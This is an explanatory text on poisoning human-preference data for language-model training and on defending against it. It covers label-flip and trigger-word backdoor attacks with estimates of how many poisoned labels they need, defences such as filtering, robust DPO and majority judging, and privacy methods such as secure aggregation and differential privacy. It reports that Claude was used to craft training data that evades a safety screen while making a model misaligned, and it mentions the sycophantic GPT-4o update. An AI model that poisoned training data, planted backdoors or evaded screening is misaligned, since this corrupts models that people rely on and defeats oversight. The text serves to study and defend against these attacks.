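A user has less control than an annotator or a supplier but needs no job or contract. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. The user got the model to sometimes produce a false statement and rewarded it when it did. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained models of about 7 billion parameters, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

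With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-way choices, compared with 5% before. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Even 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the figure for fake news to 73%.

These results are less alarming than they sound because most come from questions that offered the false statement as an option. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. The rate of false answers reached 16% only with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11% on two-way choices and 5% on open questions, though the paper calls this comparable.

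Insecure code is the exception and the most worrying result. With the same 200 examples, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can end up in a real product's training, but companies may have filters that these experiments lacked.

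### What one reversed label does

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, published in May, calculated the least number of reversed labels that could produce a given result. Their starting point follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. If the model puts the chosen response ahead by a gap g, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)). Reversing the label changes this to log(1 + exp(g)), and the difference is

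log(1 + exp(g)) − log(1 + exp(−g)) = g

In the first example of the warm and brisk responses, the gap was 1 and the two possible losses were 0.31 and 1.31.

Yang and colleagues study a simple model in which the gap g is a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses. Reversing a label adds g to the loss, so it adds the same pull on the weights at every stage of training. In their setting, this pull is at most 2β, where β is the size of DPO's drift penalty.

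To make training settle on particular weights, an attacker has to cancel the total pull of the honest comparisons at those weights. If β is 0.1 and the honest pull is 100, this takes at least 100 / 0.2 = 500 reversed labels. It may take more, because the effects of reversed labels rarely all point in the direction the attacker needs. Finding the smallest set that works is also computationally hard in general. In a real language model, the effect of a reversed label changes as training proceeds, so the bound doesn't apply directly.

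An attacker may instead add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who knows everything about the training process and can construct almost any comparison. According to Yang and colleagues, the analysis shows that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This seems hard to reconcile with an attack that needs only 100 examples among 10,000.

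### Share or absolute number?

The results are easier to reconcile if we consider how much honest data opposes the attacker. Suppose 73% of honest comparisons favour warm responses and the attacker wants brisk ones to win.

| Honest comparisons | False comparisons to add | Labels to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 461 | 231 |
| 10,000 | 4,601 | 2,301 |

Reversing a label takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it changes the margin by twice as much as adding a label. With either method, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, so ten times as much honest data requires ten times as many poisoned labels.

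But if the attacker cares only about prompts containing a word that nobody else uses, no honest comparisons contradict fifty false ones, whether the rest of the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons or a million. This is a simplification, because a neural network also applies what it has learned from other prompts, but it fits most of the evidence.

Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's behaviour on every prompt, so the attack conflicts with all the honest data. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model generally harmful without a trigger required poisoning 25% of the data when they selected the comparisons, and 50% when they chose at random. Ordinary feedback was unrelated to Hillel and colleagues' fake headlines, so it did little to counteract them. Making answers longer is a broad goal but an easy one, since the clean reward model in *RLHFPoison* already scored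 the longer response higher 42% of the time.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of false comparisons matters more than their number, because poisoning 3% of the data and training on it twice worked less well than poisoning 5% and training once. But they never added honest comparisons while holding the number of false ones fixed, so their result doesn't separate the effect of share from that of number. Hillel and colleagues did, so their evidence on this point is better, though it comes from two-way choices.

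Diluting the poison with honest data therefore defends well against broad attacks but poorly against narrow ones. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that dilution can even backfire in small models, where adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor.

### Removing suspicious labels and adding judges

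Filtering is meant to remove false labels before training. Shi and colleagues used their safety measure to discard the comparisons that seemed to teach the least about safety, or to teach the wrong lesson. Removing 4% of the comparisons this way raised the small reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing a random 4% raised it only to 93.0. Removing 10% with the measure worked slightly less well, probably because it also discarded useful borderline cases.

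This test used ordinary rather than poisoned data. In principle, the filter should also catch the attack from the same paper, because reversing a comparison's label reverses the sign of its safety score. The comparisons most useful to an attacker would therefore move to the top of the removal list. But the filter depends on a reward model trained on the same kind of data, which poison could also corrupt. Screening can also miss harmful data that looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

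Asking several people to judge each comparison can reduce the number of false labels even if nobody recognises the attack. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile, the company assigns the work at random, and honest annotators always choose the safer response. With one judge per comparison, 5% of the labels are false. Taking the majority of three judgements reduces this to 0.7%, and the majority of five to 0.1%, but these require three and five times as much work. Close calls are less well protected, because when two honest annotators disagree, a hostile third decides the result.

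Assigning comparisons to judges at random helps even when each comparison has only one judge. The attacks that succeeded with 0.5% of the data all required the attacker to choose which comparisons to poison or to put a trigger in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses, though they didn't test this. An annotator who planted a trigger would then need an accomplice to label the responses falsely.

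None of this is easy to apply to feedback buttons, because users choose their own prompts and usually nobody else sees the conversation. A company could ask paid annotators to judge a sample of the answers users rated, at least where its privacy rules allow.

### A loss that expects false labels

Another approach is to change the loss rather than the labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each label has the same known chance ε of being reversed, and look for a loss that corrects for these reversals on average.

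Call the two responses a and b. Let L(a) be the ordinary loss when the label says that a won, and C(a) the corrected loss. If a is the true winner, the label says a with probability 1 − ε and b with probability ε. The average corrected loss should equal the loss on clean data, whichever response truly won:

(1 − ε) × C(a) + ε × C(b) = L(a)

(1 − ε) × C(b) + ε × C(a) = L(b)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes C(b) and leaves

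C(a) = [(1 − ε) × L(a) − ε × L(b)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10% and the true winner 1 point ahead, the corrected loss is 0.19 for a correct label and 1.44 for a reversed one. The average is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label.

The correction makes the estimates less precise. The limit on the error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are false and 5 when 40% are. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting the factor of 5 would take 25 times as much data. Label smoothing, an older alternative, adds the two losses in proportions 1 − ε and ε instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model less confident but doesn't recover the clean loss.

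In experiments with random errors, the corrected loss did better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing. But an attacker's errors are not random. On the 50 prompts with the rare word, every label is false, and the correction treats them as 90% reliable, like all the others. It also makes the model learn faster from them. When a label agrees with the model at a gap of 1, its gradient weight is 0.27 under ordinary DPO and 0.39 under the corrected loss.

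Fu and colleagues' results support this. They measured how far one model's quality scores fell when the trigger was present. The average drop was 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with the corrected loss, so the correction hardly helped. IPO, a loss meant to reduce overfitting, did better, with an average drop of 22.7 points.

### Discarding the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposed a defence against errors chosen by an attacker. The developer assumes that the attacker has reversed at most K labels. The method scores each comparison by how strongly a reversed label could influence the model, which is β times the distance between the two responses' features. It then discards the K comparisons with the highest scores, without identifying which labels are false. Reversing a label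 doesn't change the distance, so an attacker who only reverses labels can't affect which comparisons are discarded. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those with the highest scores.

The guarantee compares the average pull during training with what it would be under ordinary DPO on the full, clean dataset. Whichever K labels the attacker reverses, the difference is at most

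(K × s + T) / N + K × s / (N − K)

Here N is the number of comparisons, T is the total score of the discarded ones and s is the highest score among the rest. The first term limits the harm from losing good data, and the second limits the effect of false labels that remain.

Suppose N is 10,000, K is 500, the discarded comparisons have an average score of 0.15 and the highest remaining score is 0.10. The first term is 0.0125 and the second 0.0053, for a total of about 0.018. But 500 reversed labels can affect ordinary DPO by at most T / N, or 0.0075. The formula's limit is always at least as high as this, so it doesn't prove that discarding data is safer. The method helps when the model would have learned much the same from the discarded comparisons as from the rest, because losing them then does far less harm than the limit allows.

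Yang and colleagues used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the highest-scoring comparisons, discarding those comparisons cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064.

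That attack is ideal for the defence because the developer discards exactly what the attacker poisons. Against the targeted attack from the May study, the best version of the defence reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118 when both methods also penalised distance from the starting weights. The main experiments and the guarantee also cover simple models with fixed features, not full language models.

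The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more good data than necessary. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the added penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20–30% of the labels, but with smaller attacks the defence sometimes did more damage than the false labels.

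## Privacy for contributors and openness to audit

Anyone trying to remove poisoned judgements wants to see who submitted what, but contributors may have good reasons to keep this secret. "Secure" can mean either that nobody can corrupt the results or that nobody can find out what a particular person said. A system can have one kind of security without the other. A show of hands is hard to rig but reveals how everyone voted. A ballot box keeps votes secret even if someone has added fake ones.

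According to *Tournesol*, contributors risk retaliation when they judge, for example, content critical of a government, an employer or a colleague. A nurse might think more people should see a video about understaffing at their own hospital than one from the hospital's press office, but not want a manager to know. Secrecy also makes coercion harder, because a manager who can look up the staff's judgements can order them to favour the press office's video and check that they obeyed.

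Suppose 50 accounts compare the hospital's video with the same ten rivals within an hour, and push the slider all the way towards the hospital's video every time. Anyone who can see the individual comparisons will notice the pattern, but someone who sees only the final score can't tell 50 fake accounts from 50 grateful patients. If only the site's operators can see the comparisons, outsiders have to trust them to look for manipulation and not to take part in it.

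### Adding up answers without seeing them

Cryptographic secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of people's inputs without learning any single input. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a version for phone keyboards that predict the next word. In federated learning, each phone trains on its owner's messages and sends the server only an update to the model. Secure aggregation also hides each phone's update from the server.

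The method also works for ratings. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate a video from 0 to 10. All sums wrap round at 100, so 126 becomes 26. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to their rating and the other subtracts from theirs.

| Contributor | Rating | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | +38 (with Ben), +81 (with Carla) | 26 |
| Ben | 2 | −38 (with Ana), +64 (with Carla) | 28 |
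| Carla | 5 | −81 (with Ana), −64 (with Ben) | 60 |

The three numbers add up to 114, which wraps round to 14, the true total. Every mask cancels because one person added it and another subtracted it. Ana was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, so nobody can learn anything about Ana's rating from the 26 alone.

The server still learns the total and whatever follows from it. A total of 30 would show that all three people gave a 10. If Ben and Carla told the server their ratings, it could work out Ana's by subtraction. The method therefore protects people better in large groups.

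If Carla's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the other two numbers add up to 54 instead of 9, because the masks shared with Carla don't cancel. To allow for this, everyone first splits the secrets behind their masks into shares and distributes them. Any two of the three shares are enough to rebuild a secret, while one alone reveals nothing. Ana and Ben can therefore give the server their shares of Carla's secrets so that it can remove her masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes this rebuilding as a major bottleneck when there are many users.

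This repair is unsafe if Carla's message was only late, because the server could use the rebuilt masks to turn the 60 back into a rating of 5. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each person add a second mask, known only to them, and split it into shares too. The others help the server remove either Carla's paired masks or Carla's second mask, but never both, so the rating in a late message stays hidden.

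This works against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn users' private data, as long as more than half of the users finish. If the server might misreport who has dropped out, the threshold rises to two-thirds. With 1,024 users who each send about a million numbers, the protocol transmits 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers unprotected would.

### False inputs behind the masks

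Nothing so far stops Ana from entering 60 instead of 7. The total would be 67, which is impossible for three ratings of at most 10, so the server could detect that somebody had cheated but not who. In a larger group, the cheating might not be detectable. If 1,000 people give an average rating of 5, one false input of 2,000 raises the average to about 7, which is still a plausible result.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that secure aggregation makes a server's other defences harder to use, because the server can't inspect individual updates. According to *RAIN* (2026), making contributions anonymous defeats defences based on reputation, which need to link each new contribution to the sender's record. Tournesol's voting rights also depend on knowing who made each judgement.

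A partial remedy is a zero-knowledge range proof, which lets the server check that a hidden number lies within an allowed range without revealing anything else about it. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation, so hostile participants can affect the result only by misreporting within the range. Ana could then replace the 7 with a 10 but not with a 60. Armadillo needs three rounds of messages, while an earlier system with similar protection needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants.

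A range proof can't show that a rating is sincere, and a hundred fake accounts can each prove that their rating of 10 is within the range. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests adding group signatures, which can prevent a registered member from submitting more than once, but someone still has to make sure that nobody registers twice.

Secure aggregation also produces only sums, which are enough to compute a mean but not, directly, a median. In principle, a server could still find the regularised median by proposing a trial score and asking everyone to send a masked +1 if their own score is higher or −1 if it is lower. It would adjust the trial score until the sum of these values balanced the regularisation, which pulls the score towards zero. With proofs that each value lies between −1 and 1, no one could move the result by more than L, even by lying every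 time. But each trial would need another secure sum and would reveal roughly how many people's scores were above the trial score. Mehestan's scaling would be even harder to compute this way, because it compares individual contributors with one another.

### What Tournesol and open datasets reveal

Tournesol's server processes everyone's individual comparisons, so "private" judgements are hidden from the public but not from the site's operators. Contributors choose for each video whether to judge it publicly or privately. A comparison enters the downloadable dataset only if the contributor has judged both videos publicly, so the nurse can hide every comparison involving the understaffing video by choosing to judge that video privately.

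Private judgements count for half as much as public ones because outsiders can't audit them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it puts videos on sensitive subjects at a disadvantage. Suppose ten fully trusted people each give the understaffing video a score of 2. Under the regularised median with L at 0.1, its combined score is 1 (displayed as 71) if they all judge publicly and 0.5 (displayed as 45) if they all judge privately.

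Open preference datasets, including OpenAssistant and PRISM, often replace names with pseudonyms. Pseudonyms let researchers measure contributor imbalance and look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. PRISM also links each contributor's choices to their survey answers.

A pseudonym is weak protection, however, because anyone who connects it to a real person can see everything that person contributed. Background information makes that connection easier. Suppose a dataset of 1,500 people records 20 countries, six age bands, two genders and five religions. That makes 1,200 possible combinations, so many contributors would have one that nobody else in the dataset shares. The details that help researchers correct for underrepresented groups can therefore also identify the few members of those groups who took part.

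### Hiding one person in a published score

Secret judgements can also leak through the results. If three fully trusted people publicly give the understaffing video a 2, an outsider can calculate that its score should be 0.3. If Tournesol publishes 0.25, the 0.05 difference is exactly the effect of one fully trusted person privately judging the video unfavourably. In a small workplace, that might be enough to identify them.

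Differential privacy prevents such firm conclusions by adding randomness to the result. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every person and every set of possible results,

P(result with their data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without their data)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. With ε at 1, the factor is about 2.7. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance that the nurse had judged a video could become at most 73% sure after seeing its score.

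Allouah and colleagues note that any L-Lipschitz resilient score can be made private with Laplace noise, a random number whose probability density is proportional to

exp(−|noise| / b), where b = L / ε

One person can move the score by at most L before noise is added, so their influence changes the probability density of any published value by a factor of at most exp(L / b), which is e^ε. The limit that stops a hostile contributor from moving the score too far therefore also helps protect the privacy of honest contributors.

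When L is 0.1 and ε is 1, b is 0.1 and the noise is larger than 0.3 only 5% of the time. The table shows how this affects videos that different numbers of people have scored at 2.

| People | Score before noise | Range after noise, 95% of the time | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 86 to 92 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 51 |
| None | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −29 to 29 |

The noise barely matters for the first video but overwhelms the other two. Out of 10,000 videos with a true score of zero, about 650 would reach Tournesol's recommendation threshold of 20 through noise alone. Changing L wouldn't help much, because n people can move a score by at most n × L and the noise is typically about L / ε. The ratio of the two is n × ε whatever L is, so only more contributors or weaker privacy can make the scores of little-known videos reliable.

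Protecting all of a person's judgements takes much more noise. Allouah and colleagues state their privacy theorem for the whole set of scores, but their one-sentence proof supports it only for one score at a time. If someone's comparisons affect 38 scores, each score leaks a little information, and the values of ε add up. Keeping the total at 1 would require noise with b at 3.8, which would obscure even the score of 2. Mehestan makes this worse because one person can slightly affect the scale of every score. Publishing updated scores with fresh noise leaks more information each time.

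Tournesol did not provide differential privacy in August 2023 and left it for future work. Because each video had so few contributors, adding it would have meant either very noisy scores or very weak privacy.

### Training language models on private preferences

Keeping a preference dataset secret doesn't guarantee privacy if the trained model is public. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that an attacker may work out whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference), and that the model may memorise sensitive examples and repeat them.

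The standard defence, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to every parameter, but it works badly for preferences. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF with DPO. Even with a very weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), the model favoured the response people had chosen in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long.

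Their own method, PrivDPO, assumes that the prompt and both responses are public, so it hides only which response the contributor chose. Suppose the model puts the warm response 1 point ahead of the brisk one, so that a warm choice normally pulls it by 0.27 towards warmth and a brisk choice by 0.73 the other way. The direction would reveal the choice to anyone who saw the update. PrivDPO therefore picks one of two stronger pulls at random. With ε at 1, the chances are:

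| Contributor's choice | Pull of 0.85 towards warm | Pull of 1.31 towards brisk | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 73% | 27% | 0.27 towards warm |
| Brisk | 27% | 73% | 0.73 towards brisk |

Either choice can produce either pull, so seeing a pull changes the odds that the contributor made a particular choice by a factor of at most 2.7. Each choice's average pull is the same as in ordinary DPO, so the randomness mostly cancels over many comparisons. This is mathematically equivalent to reversing 27% of the labels at random and then using the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO* with an error rate of 27%. Reversing labels without the correction gives the same privacy but biases the training.

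Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the response people had chosen.

| Model | No privacy | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Reversed labels, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 61.1% |

At ε = 1, privacy protection lowered performance by between 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points. Most results come from a single training run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the smallest differences are uncertain. The drop at ε = 0.5 is clearly larger, around five points.

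The guarantee covers each comparison separately, so it weakens as a person contributes more. The median contributor to Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. With ε at 1 for each, that person's total could reach 67, which gives no meaningful protection. The guarantee also assumes that training uses each comparison only once, and the developer still sees every choice. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a stricter definition that protects all of one person's labels together. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies differential privacy only while training the reward model. The chatbot can then learn from that model without revealing more about the contributors' labels.

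Federated RLHF could hide choices from the developer as well, by having each contributor's device train on that person's comparisons and send only a masked update. This would be demanding for phones, since an update to all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model is about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Developers could make updates smaller by training only part of the model. But a server that can recover only the sum of the updates can't check whether one of them contains a backdoor. A range proof limits the size of an update but doesn't restrict how it changes the model's behaviour.
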